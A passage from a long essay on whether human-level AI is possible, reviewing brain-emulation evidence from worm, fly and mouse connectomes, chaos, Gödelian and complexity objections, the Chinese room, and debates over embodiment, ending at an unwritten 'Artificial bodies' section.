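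In *Whole Brain Emulation*, the roadmap that much later work follows, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) rank the levels of detail that an emulation might need. The coarsest models represent whole mental functions and the connections between brain regions. Finer models represent networks of firing neurons, then the electrical behaviour of different parts of each cell, then the cell's chemistry and proteins, and finally single molecules and quantum effects. Coarse models need less computing power but much more understanding, because the modeller has to know what each region does. The finest models follow simple, general rules, but they involve far too many things to measure and compute.

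The roadmap predicted that emulating a brain would require modeling it at roughly the level of neurons and synapses. A passage in Fight Aging!'s *A Preliminary Roadmap to Whole Brain Emulation* lists what that would take: modestly better microscopes, more automation of scanning and image processing, and a research push on inferring how neurons function. Microscopes and automation have improved well since then, but researchers are still stuck on inferring function.

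### Worms, flies and a speck of mouse

The roundworm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has about 300 neurons. Researchers published its connectome in 1986, after about fifteen years of tracing neurons by hand with coloured pens. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the connectome covered about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions with muscles and 600 direct electrical connections, and it combined pieces of several worms.

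Nearly forty years later, nobody has emulated the worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, has a model that can crawl. BAAIWorm, from 2024, simulates 136 of the worm's neurons in detail, and a body with 96 muscles. It reproduces the zigzag path that worms take towards an attractive chemical, and the correlations between its neurons' activity are close to those recorded in real worms. It does not yet reproduce the worm's other behaviours, such as learning which smells go with food.

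Some evidence from the worm supports Cao. One team activated neurons one at a time, measured the effect on others across 23,433 pairs, and found that signals often didn't travel as the wiring would predict. The explanation was that neurons also signal outside the synapses, through molecules that drift between cells. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm includes neuropeptides, a large family of these molecules.

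But the worm is also evidence that a lot of detail doesn't matter. As many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between genetically identical worms of the same age, yet they all still crawl and find food. A worm's normal behavior must therefore tolerate a lot of variation in wiring, at least of the kind that occurs naturally.

In 2024 a consortium called FlyWire published the connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software produced the initial map, and people spent 33 person-years correcting it. A team led by Philip Shiu turned the connectome into a model using leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. They took the connections from the map and inferred from each neuron's chemistry whether it excites or inhibits others. The only number they adjusted was the strength of a single synapse, which they assumed was the same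 throughout the brain. They set it so that stimulating the fly's sugar sensors produced about 80% of the maximum firing in a neuron that helps extend its mouthparts.

The model's neurons never fire on their own, there are no electrical connections between them, and hunger isn't simulated. Even so, 91% of 164 predictions agreed with experiments. The team mostly tested feeding and antenna cleaning. They compared the model's activity with recordings from real flies, silenced neurons in both, and checked whether switching on particular neurons in live flies produced the behaviour they expected. Shiu is a co-author of the *State of Brain Emulation Report*, so its praise for the model isn't independent.

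A different model simulates about 45,000 neurons in part of the fly's visual system. Its makers knew the wiring but not the strengths of the connections, so they trained the network to detect motion in film clips. The model's neurons came to respond to particular directions of movement, as the corresponding neurons do in real flies, even though it wasn't trained on recordings of fly neurons. The model worked much less well with the wrong wiring.

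These results count against the strongest reading of Cao's objection, because a wiring diagram and very simple model neurons explain much about at least some of a fly's behaviour. However, feeding and grooming are close to reflexes, and a fly also learns, courts and fights. The evidence is weakest for the flexible behaviour that matters most for general intelligence.

Emulating a mammal's brain is much further off. In 2025 researchers published the wiring of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about 0.2% of its brain. The sample contains roughly 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software found the synapses, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons. The largest human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the brain. People had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues describe whole-brain models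 of mice and humans as proofs of concept. Some simulations on large computers approach the size of a human brain, but they use simplified neurons and can't use a real human wiring diagram because nobody has one.

Mapping neurons has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, compared with about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are larger and harder to trace.

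Recording neural activity is harder because the animal has to be alive. No one has yet recorded individual pulses from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to stay extremely difficult. They propose studying small animals to learn rules for inferring what a neuron does from its structure and molecules, then applying those rules to larger brains. Nobody can make such inferences reliably yet. This makes predicted dates for human brain emulation doubtful, but it hardly suggests that emulation is impossible.

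### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, released a video of a virtual fly walking across sand to slices of banana, stopping to clean itself and then eating, next to a display of flickering dots that represented its brain. The company's chief executive wrote on X, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reported the company's figures for the simulated brain, which were more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses.

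The company's own explanation is much more modest. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a combination of existing parts: Shiu's brain model, the model of the visual system, and a simulated fly body called NeuroMechFly. Shiu now works at the company. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model, and a few neurons that carry commands down from the brain steer the body. A real fly has over a thousand such neurons. The developers partly chose by hand what each command should do, and they call the visual activity "decorative" because it has little effect on behaviour.

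The brain model doesn't move the legs, either. It gives what amount to commands such as "forward" or "left", and a controller that others had already trained to imitate walking flies turns these into leg movements. The blog post *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord do this in a real fly, and that Eon's model has none of them. The post argues that a short script (if dusty, groom; if there is sugar, eat; otherwise, walk) could replace the whole brain model and the video would look much the same.

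The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* describes an experiment in which a group led by Bing Wen Brunton at the University of Washington connected a simulated worm brain to a simulated fly body. The group used deep reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to link the worm's motor neurons to the fly's legs, and the combined model walked. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist who wasn't involved, said that a random network connected in this way might walk too.

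The comparison isn't perfect. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning, whereas Eon says it chose by hand the connections to controllers trained by imitation. In either case, you can infer very little about the brain model from a realistic walk. Shiu told The Transmitter it was fair to say that the model was "not a full blown copy of a fly", and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

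The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, argues in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that a proper test must compare the activity inside the model with activity in a living fly. Chalmers's standard for AI concerns only behaviour, but the virtual fly would still fail it. The standard includes dispositions, meaning how a system would behave in other situations, and a script with three rules would fail as soon as the fly met a rival, a mate or a threat. Comparing internal activity is still useful because nobody can test every situation, and a model with the right internal causes is more likely to cope with untested ones.

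The 164 predictions are therefore much better evidence than the video. They concern particular neurons, and a script with the rule "if sugar, eat" wouldn't produce them.

### Chaos and the double pendulum

Even a very good model of a brain would diverge from the original. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, shows why. If pushed hard enough, it is *chaotic*, meaning that tiny differences in how it starts quickly grow into large differences in where it goes.

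Suppose an error in the pendulum's angle grows tenfold every second. An error of a millionth of a degree in the starting angle will grow to a whole degree after six seconds, and soon after that the simulation will be useless for predicting where the real pendulum is. Measuring the starting angle a thousand times more accurately adds only three seconds. In general, if an error of size *e* grows tenfold every *t* seconds, it reaches size *E* after *t* × log₁₀(*E*/*e*) seconds. Because of the logarithm, even huge improvements in accuracy make the prediction last only slightly longer.

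Brains are far more complicated than pendulums, and if they are chaotic too, no simulation will predict a particular brain's behaviour for long. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith base a broader argument against AI partly on how such complex systems behave.

But the simulated pendulum still behaves like a double pendulum. It never swings higher than its energy allows, and from similar starts its lower arm flips over about as often as the real one's. If you watched the two side by side without labels, you couldn't tell which was which. The simulation's drift away from the real pendulum doesn't count against it, because a second real pendulum, released as nearly as possible in the same way, would drift away from the first too.

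Chalmers requires an emulation to reproduce only approximate patterns of behaviour, so it doesn't need to match the original brain moment by moment. By that measure, *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* sets too strict a standard by requiring a digital system that behaves identically to the original. Its example is a program that emulates an old games console and never departs from what the console would have done. A console is digital, and its circuits continually correct small voltage errors by restoring each signal to a one or zero. No known mechanism in the brain does this for every cell.

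Behaving like a typical brain may not be enough for a mind. Unlike a pendulum, a person adding 17 and 25 can get the answer wrong. If a small error in a simulated neuron could grow until the answer came out as 43 instead of 42, it would be little reassurance that the error was typical of a brain.

Real brains have the same problem, though, and evidently cope with it. Synapses are unreliable, body temperature varies, and people drink coffee, yet they still get simple sums right. So whatever produces the answers must tolerate disturbances far larger than a computer's rounding errors. Chaos may affect which thoughts occur to someone on the way to work, but it can't have much effect on sums that the person gets right every time. An emulation that included the same stabilising processes should get them right as well.

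This reply holds only if the model is right about how the brain works. A simulated double pendulum without friction will keep swinging forever, while a real one slows down and stops. The error comes from the missing friction, not from chaos, so measuring the starting angle more carefully won't fix it. Leaving neuropeptides out of a simulated brain may be a mistake of this kind. Making every synapse slightly too strong may be another, because errors in the same direction don't cancel out, and too much excitation can cause a seizure. An emulation would also have to stay stable while it learned for years, and existing models of whole brains mostly don't learn at all.

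Lack of data currently seems to be a bigger obstacle than chaos. Zanichelli and colleagues describe artificial neural networks that learned from recordings of 284 worms and could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. For one type of network, each doubling of the data cut the error by a factor of about 1.57. If the trend continued, recordings from about 8,400 worms would extend the predictions roughly ninefold. If chaos already limited the predictions, more data wouldn't have helped so much.

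Because of chaos, an emulation might order tea on a day when the person scanned would have ordered coffee. This matters to someone who wants the copy to do exactly what she would have done, but not for human-level AI, as long as the emulation can also do things like read the menu, work out the bill and learn a new card game. Such an emulation would have about the abilities of the person scanned, and a more accurate scan wouldn't make it any cleverer.

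## Arguments that thinking cannot be computed

Someone can agree that the brain is a physical thing with general intelligence and still deny that a computer could do its work. Several of the best-known objections to AI take this form. Some would rule out only digital computers, which leaves step 3 of the argument intact because that step requires only some non-biological system. According to others, a machine might do everything a person does but would not understand what it was doing. All of them concern what a machine could be or do, whereas Iris van Rooij and colleagues' theorem concerns how hard a human-like program would be to find.

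### Gödel's theorem

A *formal system* is a set of axioms and rules for deriving further statements, precise enough that a computer can check every step. It is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that every consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some truth about whole numbers unproved.

For any such system F, he constructed a statement G about whole numbers that in effect means "F does not prove G". If F proved G, it could also prove that it had done so, because checking a proof is a kind of arithmetic. But that amounts to proving the opposite of G, so F would be inconsistent. A consistent F therefore doesn't prove G, and since that is what G means, G is true.

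The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose (1994) used the theorem to argue that people can do mathematics that no program can:

1. Suppose a computer could do all the mathematics that a certain person can do. Then some formal system F captures everything she can prove.
2. By Gödel's theorem, F has a true statement G that it cannot prove.
3. The person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
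4. So she can do some mathematics that F doesn't capture, which contradicts the supposition.

The argument depends mainly on step 3. Gödel's reasoning shows that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F itself can prove this conditional statement. To conclude that G is true, the person also has to know that F is consistent. Since F captures her whole mathematical ability, she would have to know that no two things she could ever prove would contradict each other. Mathematicians have been wrong about consistency before. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from a set of axioms, and his second volume was at the printer's in 1902 when Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him that the axioms led to a contradiction.

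A recent restatement, Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025), avoids the difficulty by assuming an idealised person who never endorses a false statement of a certain simple kind (that every whole number passes some test a computer could run), or who is at least entitled to trust the system in question. But no actual brain is infallible, so a computer doesn't have to be infallible to match one. Gödel's theorem doesn't stop a program that makes and corrects mistakes from asserting its own G. The restatement also assumes a fixed machine rather than one that keeps getting stronger. A computer that keeps learning from books and teachers, as people do, isn't obviously fixed in that sense.

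It is also odd to call a mind inferior because it cannot reach one truth. An old reply to Lucas uses the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, so the sentence is true. Everyone else can assert it consistently, but that does not make them more intelligent than Lucas.

The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, also doubts step 3. He adds that even if people could always recognise such truths, the abilities they use to get by in the world might still be computable. In that case a computer would fall short of people in one area of logic but might match them at everything else.

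Penrose's view allows for artificial minds. He thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he accepts that the brain is a mechanical system. Chalmers's reply that a machine could also use exotic quantum processes therefore applies. Lucas drew the wider conclusion that people surpass any machine. But Gödel's theorem is about formal systems, so it doesn't support his claim about machines that don't work like them.

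### Systems too complex to model

A far more sweeping objection comes from Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. Their case depends on a premise about engineering, which Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, a review of the first edition, sets out along with the others:

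1. Human intelligence is a capability of the brain and nervous system, which form a complex dynamic system.
2. Nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that lets it operate inside a computer.
3. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate that system in software.
4. So nobody can engineer human-level intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith define a complex system by seven criteria, which Simon goes through. The system's parts come and go, and may change in kind. They have different functions, which can also change. Several of the basic forces of physics act at once. Averaging over the system's possible states doesn't predict its next state. Energy from outside keeps it from reaching equilibrium, its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting, and it is chaotic. Living things meet all seven criteria. Landgrebe and Smith contrast them with *logic systems*, such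 as simple engineered devices, which people can predict from physics and logic.

Premise 2 could mean two things, and Rapaport thinks Landgrebe and Smith waver between them. One is that no known mathematics can model complex systems well enough, which he calls the "Epistemic Cannot". The other is that no mathematics ever could, which he calls the "Logical Cannot". Landgrebe and Smith need the second, and they say they mean it. They compare their claim to the result that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Turing proved this by showing that such a program would lead to a contradiction, and Rapaport points out that Landgrebe and Smith have no such proof. They mostly examine existing methods one by one, find each inadequate, and cite the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg that nothing better is coming.

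When the first edition came out, Smith said in *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (University at Buffalo, 2022) that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of the calculus. "We are not holding our breath," he added. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined the calculus either, yet their descendants invented it.

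His other main objection is that a machine doesn't need a perfect model of the brain, because human drivers crash, people miss puns, and a machine only has to come within the range of human ability. This is a little unfair to Landgrebe and Smith, because their definition, which Simon quotes, allows an adequate model to be approximate as long as its errors don't matter for its purpose. But by that definition, they have to show that every possible model of the brain would make errors that matter for intelligence, and they can't show that just by showing that brains are hard to predict.

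Simon's reply is much like the one about the double pendulum: a model could fail to predict any particular brain and still have human-level intelligence. He adds that its intelligence needn't even closely resemble a human's. He compares it to 1980s drum machines, which still made music even though they sounded mechanical because they couldn't reproduce all the small variations in a human drummer's timing.

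Landgrebe and Smith also argue that people must be doing something other than computing, because they cope with complex systems that no computer can model adequately, such as the weather, markets and other people. Simon questions how well people cope. Nobody knows whether it will rain on their street at three o'clock a month from now, so people pack both sun cream and an umbrella. Rules of thumb like this are easy to compute, and a computer that coped as well as people do would be good enough.

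Landgrebe and Smith also give a shorter argument for premise 2. Because any program consists of simple logical operations, they argue, it can only model a logic system. Simon thinks this confuses what a model is made of with what it represents. A weather map, for example, is made of paper and ink but represents the weather. He accepts that some questions about complex systems provably can't be answered by any algorithm, and he grants premise 2 for the sake of argument, but he doubts whether intelligence requires answering those questions.

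The history of technology counts against premise 3. People cooked over fires long before anyone had a theory of combustion. They also built steam engines, which Rapaport notes are among Landgrebe and Smith's own examples of systems that resist full mathematical analysis. He also sees no reason why a machine should have to emulate a brain. He likens the argument to saying that the only way to the moon is by ladder, and that no ladder is long enough.

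The first edition claimed that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. ChatGPT appeared a few months later. Rapaport thinks ChatGPT understands nothing, but he concedes that it arguably responds this way.

If the argument worked, it would rule out more than digital computers. Simon reads it as also covering analogue computers, which store information in continuous physical quantities, and premise 3 excludes every other way of engineering human-level intelligence. Only narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, would still be possible.

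### Deciding what is relevant

Suppose you are doing a sudoku and smell smoke. Everything relevant to the puzzle is on the page, and the rules determine what counts as a solution. No rule of sudoku covers the smoke, but you would stop anyway, while a sudoku program would keep filling in the grid.

In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) argue that every algorithm works in a "small world", where someone has already defined every problem. Organisms live in a "large world" of ambiguous clues and endless things they might attend to, so they have to work out what a problem is before they can solve it. The researchers call this ability *relevance realization* and say that all living things have it, including bacteria.

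Smoke matters to you because you want to stay alive. On this account, things can be relevant only to something with goals of its own, and such goals come from being a fragile, mortal body that has to keep rebuilding itself. Machines have only the purposes that people give them, so the problem of relevance never arises for algorithms. Jaeger and colleagues add that an organism's goals, its actions and the opportunities around it continually reshape one another, and that no algorithm can capture this process completely.

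Much of the argument depends on the claim that algorithms can solve only problems that someone has coded in advance, "explicitly or implicitly". But a spam filter learns from examples which words indicate spam, including words its makers never thought of. If this doesn't count as implicit coding, the claim is false. If it does, it isn't clear why a much better learner couldn't implicitly contain the ability to deal with smoke, tax returns and quantum chemistry.

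Jaeger and colleagues could answer that the filter still has a borrowed goal, since people wanted less spam. That is true, but a borrowed goal may be enough for useful work. An accountant can find the relevant receipts for a client even if she doesn't care about the client's tax bill. She does have goals of her own, such as getting paid, and perhaps nobody without their own goals can be flexible enough to do accounts. But this is a claim about what it takes to perform well, and the fact that living things can die doesn't establish it.

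The paper distinguishes simulating a cognitive process, which it describes as approximating it, from claiming that the process is a computation. Human-level AI needs only a good enough approximation. The objection also leaves open other kinds of machine. *Closing the Loop* (2024), a paper on how life began to handle information, agrees that standard algorithms can't fully capture relevance realization, but objects that Jaeger and colleagues consider only Turing machines and conventional computer designs. They use "machine" to mean a physical device that runs algorithms, so their argument doesn't exclude an artificial organism that maintains itself and pursues its own survival.

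### The cost of running a mind

Philosophers often defend the possibility of thinking machines by appealing to *substrate independence*, the claim that thinking doesn't depend on any particular physical material. In *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, Paul Thagard (2022) objects that real information processing takes energy, and that the amount depends on the material. He concludes that thinking in the real world does depend on its material, and that nobody should use substrate independence to show that AI is feasible.

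Both premises are true, but they don't show that silicon can't think. Adding up a shopping bill takes a different amount of energy with an abacus, a phone or a pencil, but the answer is the same. Thagard would need the further premise that no silicon system could do the brain's work with any amount of energy that people could supply.

The energy argument works better against technological feasibility than against possibility in principle. A program that needed more electricity than the world generates would be infeasible even if the laws of nature allowed it. Energy limits could also explain why brains evolved as they did, but that would not show that engineers, who can draw on power stations, must build AI the same way. Thagard's conclusion removes one reason for believing that AI is feasible, but it doesn't rule out finding other evidence, for example by building such a system.

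### Simulated storms and simulated calculators

In an article in The Conversation, the engineer and neuroscientist Colin Hales likens a computed mind to computed fire and computed flight. He says that if you fly from Melbourne to London in a flight simulator, you will still be in Melbourne when you climb out. He thinks AI researchers have likewise been building better and better simulations of a mind while wondering why they never get a real one.

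He argues that a computed model of a natural process isn't the process itself, and that thinking is a natural process, so a computed model of thinking isn't thinking. The argument depends on the first premise being true of every natural process, and the examples of fire and flight are not enough to show that it is.

A simulated calculator really does add, even though a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. The calculator program on a laptop imitates the buttons and screen of a physical calculator, but if you type in 17 + 25, you get 42, and you can use that answer to pay a bill. Rapaport makes the general point that an emulation can sometimes be the real thing, in particular when it emulates information processing.

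Whether a simulation can do the same job as the real thing depends on what the job has to produce. A storm has to produce water and wind, and a computer's calculations contain neither. A calculator has to produce the right answer, which can come from gears, transistors or a program that simulates either. So a model may or may not do the job it models, depending on whether that job is more like raining or more like adding.

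Much of what people use intelligence for is like adding, in that simulating it produces the real result. If a simulated mathematician produces a valid proof, it is a real proof, and a real laboratory can use a simulated chemist's design for a drug. Carpentry looks more like raining, because a simulated carpenter makes no real tables, just as simulated rain gets nothing wet. But with cameras and robot arms, the program can make tables, and it still has to work out where to cut because the arms supply only the strength. A simulated storm connected to a garden sprinkler could also get you wet, but the sprinkler would supply everything that makes it a storm.

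None of this proves that a computer can do all the thinking a brain does. Hales believes that brains depend on electromagnetic fields as well as on the pulses that neurons send one another. If these fields affect thinking, a model that left them out would get wrong answers, but that would be a fault in the model, which someone could try to correct by calculating the fields too.

Consciousness may be like a storm in that simulating it does not produce it. Poczobut's *Czy świadomość jest niezależna od substratu?* (Polish for "Is consciousness independent of substrate?") uses as an epigraph a passage by Thagard, who accepts that some future simulations might be conscious. He finds it equally plausible that they won't be, "just as simulations of ocean waves are not wet".

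Hales thinks artificial general intelligence is possible and wants to build it from inorganic brain tissue that uses the same physics as the brain, made with materials the chip industry already uses. If he succeeded, he would confirm step 3.

### Performance without understanding

In the most famous objection to thinking machines, the *Chinese room* (1980), the philosopher John Searle assumes that a machine could answer questions as well as a person. He imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book. People pass him questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in the book and copies out the shapes it prescribes in reply. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding. A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system might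 understand Chinese even if he doesn't.

Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a stored list. It would sound intelligent without working anything out. The list would be far too long for anyone to store, but this doesn't affect Block's argument, which is about what the word "intelligent" means.

Feser (2026) similarly argues that definitions that count calculators and chess programs as intelligent fail to separate intelligence from mimicry, much as defining gold as "a yellowish metal" fails to separate it from fool's gold (pyrite). But fool's gold fails tests that gold passes, such as flattening under a hammer instead of shattering, whereas a chess program that merely mimics skill still wins at chess.

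These objections change little for the existence proof, which concerns only performance, but they matter a great deal to whether a machine could suffer or mean what it says. Chalmers thinks that a system with the brain's internal computational structure, as well as its outputs, would also have an inner mental life. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* is less hopeful, holding that artificial consciousness is unlikely on current trends but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing.

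### The objections side by side

| Objection | What it denies | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas and Penrose | An algorithm can match human mathematical insight | Programs that match people elsewhere; machines that use non-algorithmic physics |
| Landgrebe and Smith | Anyone can engineer human-level intelligence | Narrow AI |
| Jaeger and colleagues | An algorithm can fully capture how organisms decide what is relevant | Approximate simulations; perhaps artificial organisms |
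| Thagard | Substrate independence shows that AI is feasible | AI, if there is other evidence that it is feasible |
| Hales | A computed model of a brain thinks | Inorganic brain tissue with the brain's own physics |
| Searle | Running a program is enough for understanding | Programs that perform as well as people |
| Block | Intelligent behaviour is enough for intelligence | Machines that behave exactly as intelligent people do |

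## Whether intelligence needs a body and a culture

Everyone known to have general intelligence has had a living body, a childhood and a culture. Some critics therefore argue that the existence proof applies only to a whole person living among other people, and proves nothing about a program running by itself in a data centre.

The logic is sound. As with the brain in a vat, anyone who leaves out the body has to assume that nothing essential goes with it. Whether that is true depends on what the body contributes, and the objection runs together three claims about *embodiment*, which means having a body that senses and acts in the world:

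- Nothing can become intelligent without a body.
- Nothing can use its intelligence without a body.
- The body has to be a living one that maintains itself.

A child might need a body to learn to think but not to go on thinking, just as a builder needs a wooden frame to put up a stone arch but can take the frame away once the last stone is in. If a mind does need a body throughout, a robot's might be good enough, unless the body has to be alive.

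### Dreyfus and the warm classroom

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued with AI researchers from the 1960s onwards, thought that intelligence grows out of bodily skill. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) recalls that Marvin Minsky, who led MIT's AI laboratory, expected a few million facts about everyday objects to give a computer common sense. Dreyfus thought it would be harder for the computer to know which facts mattered at any moment than to store them. One version of this difficulty is the *frame problem*, in which a program has to work out which of its stored facts are out of date after something in the world changes.

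Minsky suggested equipping a program with descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, each listing the facts that normally matter there. Dreyfus replied that the program would first have to recognise that it was at a birthday party. For that, he said, it would need another description listing the facts that matter for recognising one, and so on without end.

In his view people avoid this regress because they don't look anything up. Years of getting around in rooms have changed how a classroom looks to a teacher, so when it gets too warm she is drawn to the windows. She ignores the chalk dust in the corners but not the chalk marks on the blackboard, and it never occurs to her that writing "open windows" on the board might open them.

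The regress is a serious problem for a program that relies on descriptions somebody typed in, but much less clearly a problem for one that learns. Dreyfus did not rule out that computers could learn in the right way. He was hopeful about a model by the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who studied how rabbits recognise smells. In the model, which Freeman ran on a computer, learning a new smell reshapes the whole pattern of brain activity instead of adding a fact to a list.

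Dreyfus saw the body as the remaining obstacle. He argued that what matters to people depends on their needs, their size, how they move and where they grew up. To learn to act intelligently in our world, a program would therefore need a model of "a body very much like ours", with pleasures, pains and a cultural background. He thought such programs "haven't a chance of being realized in the real world".

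That is a claim about technological feasibility. If a detailed enough model of a body would do, a computer could in principle have one, though it is unclear how detailed the model has to be. A vet learns what matters to a horse without having a horse's body, although it probably helps that she knows what hunger and pain are like.

### Robots that look instead of remembering

Rodney Brooks, who built robots at MIT, said Dreyfus was right that people's dealings with the world depend closely on their bodies. Earlier robots used their sensors to build an internal model of the room, planned a route through it, and then moved. If somebody moved a chair in the meantime, the plan was wrong. Brooks's robots kept checking their sensors and reacted to whatever was there, on the principle that "the best model of the world is the world itself". In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) made embodiment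 one of the two cornerstones of his approach. The other was *situatedness*, dealing directly with the surrounding world rather than with a description of it.

*Intelligence without Representation*, a retrospective that shares its title with an earlier paper by Brooks, quotes his objection to the objective world model that AI researchers had come to expect, in which every object has its own entry, "tracked and identified over time". He also noted that people often criticised him for advocating no internal representation at all.

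Brooks's robots showed that a machine can get around a room without an internal model of the world, but not that it can do everything without one. A machine can avoid a chair by sensing it, but planning next summer's holiday involves things it can't yet observe. Dreyfus admired the robots but compared them to ants, because they responded to a few fixed features of their surroundings and learned nothing. Brooks and the philosopher Daniel Dennett later tried to build a humanoid robot called Cog, which was supposed to speak, handle objects and look after itself. According to Dreyfus, Cog achieved none of its goals and ended up in a museum. Dennett attributed the failure to a shortage of graduate students.

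Brooks was mainly recommending that researchers start with simple creatures that move about and work upwards. *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to him, argues that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for this research, and that researchers could study complete agents in software environments such as operating systems and databases. A program in an operating system can delete a file, find that the disk is still full, and try something else. It has no physical body, but it acts and observes the results. If that counts as having a body, software can easily meet the requirement.

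### What people learn with the senses they have

The case that intelligence needs a richer body comes partly from *enactivism*, the view that a creature brings about its mind by acting in its surroundings. Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch set it out in *The Embodied Mind* (1991). They describe an experiment on kittens that grew up in the dark, except for sessions in an apparatus like a merry-go-round. Each kitten in one group walked around, pulling a kitten from the other group in a basket, so both groups saw much the same things. When released, the walkers behaved normally, but the passengers bumped into things and fell over edges.

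Evidently, seeing alone was not enough to teach the kittens to use their eyes. The philosopher Alva Noë, who helped develop the enactive account of perception, extends it to thought, arguing that concepts and sensorimotor skills are both "skills of access". *A Roadmap for Embodied and Social Grounding in LLMs* (2024) likewise argues that a person is a body rather than something that inhabits one, and that people learn against a background of bodily experience from the start of life.

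But the passengers lacked the ability to guide their movements by sight, and unsurprisingly they needed to move to acquire it. People whose bodies can do very little are better evidence about general intelligence.

The most discussed of them is a patient whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks called Madeleine. She was blind from birth, had cerebral palsy, and was about sixty when she entered a New York hospital in 1980. According to LitCharts' study guide to Sacks's book *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat*, she was intelligent and knew a huge number of books that other people had helped her read. She called her hands "godforsaken lumps of dough" and said she could do nothing with them, although Sacks found them only mildly spastic. So she had learned most of what she knew without seeing things or picking them up.

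Madeleine could learn through conversation, but others have relied on different abilities. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months, learned English by touch from words that a teacher spelled into her hand, and took a university degree. The Irish writer Christopher Nolan had cerebral palsy from birth. He could see, but he had very little movement and could neither speak nor use his hands. He typed with a stick attached to his forehead and published his first book at fifteen.

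No single sense or limb is therefore essential to acquiring intelligence, though this doesn't show that a person could do without all of them. A learner needs some way to take in information and probably some way to ask questions or try things out, both of which a computer can have.

People seem to need even less of a body to use intelligence they already have. After a stroke in 1995, the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby could move little more than his left eyelid. He composed a memoir in his head and dictated it by blinking while an assistant recited the alphabet. He still had a living body that sent signals to his brain, so his case doesn't prove that a brain could think without a body. But his ability to compose sentences doesn't seem to have depended on moving his arms and legs. A program can also report its results without a body, for example by displaying them on a screen.

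### The argument over Madeleine

Douglas Lenat, an AI pioneer, cited Madeleine's case against Dreyfus, arguing that if she could become fluent without a normally functioning body, so could a computer. The sociologist Harry Collins agreed with Lenat about the body but, as *Expertise revisited I* (2016) recounts, still held that computers could not be intelligent, because nobody could bring them up as members of a society.

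Collins spent decades among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, and learned about their work through conversation. He eventually passed as one of them in a test, although he had never done any of the physics. In *Interactional Imogen*, Collins (2020) calls this *interactional expertise*, which is fluency in the language of a practice without the ability to carry it out. Dreyfus denied that anyone could understand a practice this way. Collins points out that Dreyfus therefore had to say that nobody could coach a sport well without having played it at the highest level.

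Collins (2004), in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, argues that a community's language depends on its members' bodies, but that someone without such a body can still learn the language from them. In Collins's example, people have a word for chairs because most people have legs that bend in a way suited to sitting.

By 2020 he had decided he agreed with Lenat too hastily. Cats and dogs grow up in human homes, surrounded by conversation, but none has ever taken part in it. Madeleine could learn from conversation because she had a human brain, which evolved together with the human body and human speech, whereas a computer starts without the benefit of that evolution.

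This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that conversation alone would make any computer intelligent. But although the brain's design came from evolution, a machine might get a suitable design another way. Collins accepts this, and thinks it reasonable to claim that if researchers could build a machine that mimicked a human brain, it could join any human society through talk alone. He leaves open whether anyone can build such a machine without evolving it in a body.

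Dreyfus and the philosopher Evan Selinger made another reply to Lenat. According to Collins's account of their exchange, which includes *Interactional expertise and embodiment* (Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins, 2007), they argued that Madeleine did have a body in the sense that mattered. She could tell up from down and front from back, and she could feel gravity and movement. That is true, so she is not an example of a disembodied mind. But Collins complains that people who think such a *generalised body* is necessary have never specified the minimum. Until they do, nobody can tell whether a wheeled robot with a camera and a balance sensor has enough of a body.

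### Artificial bodies

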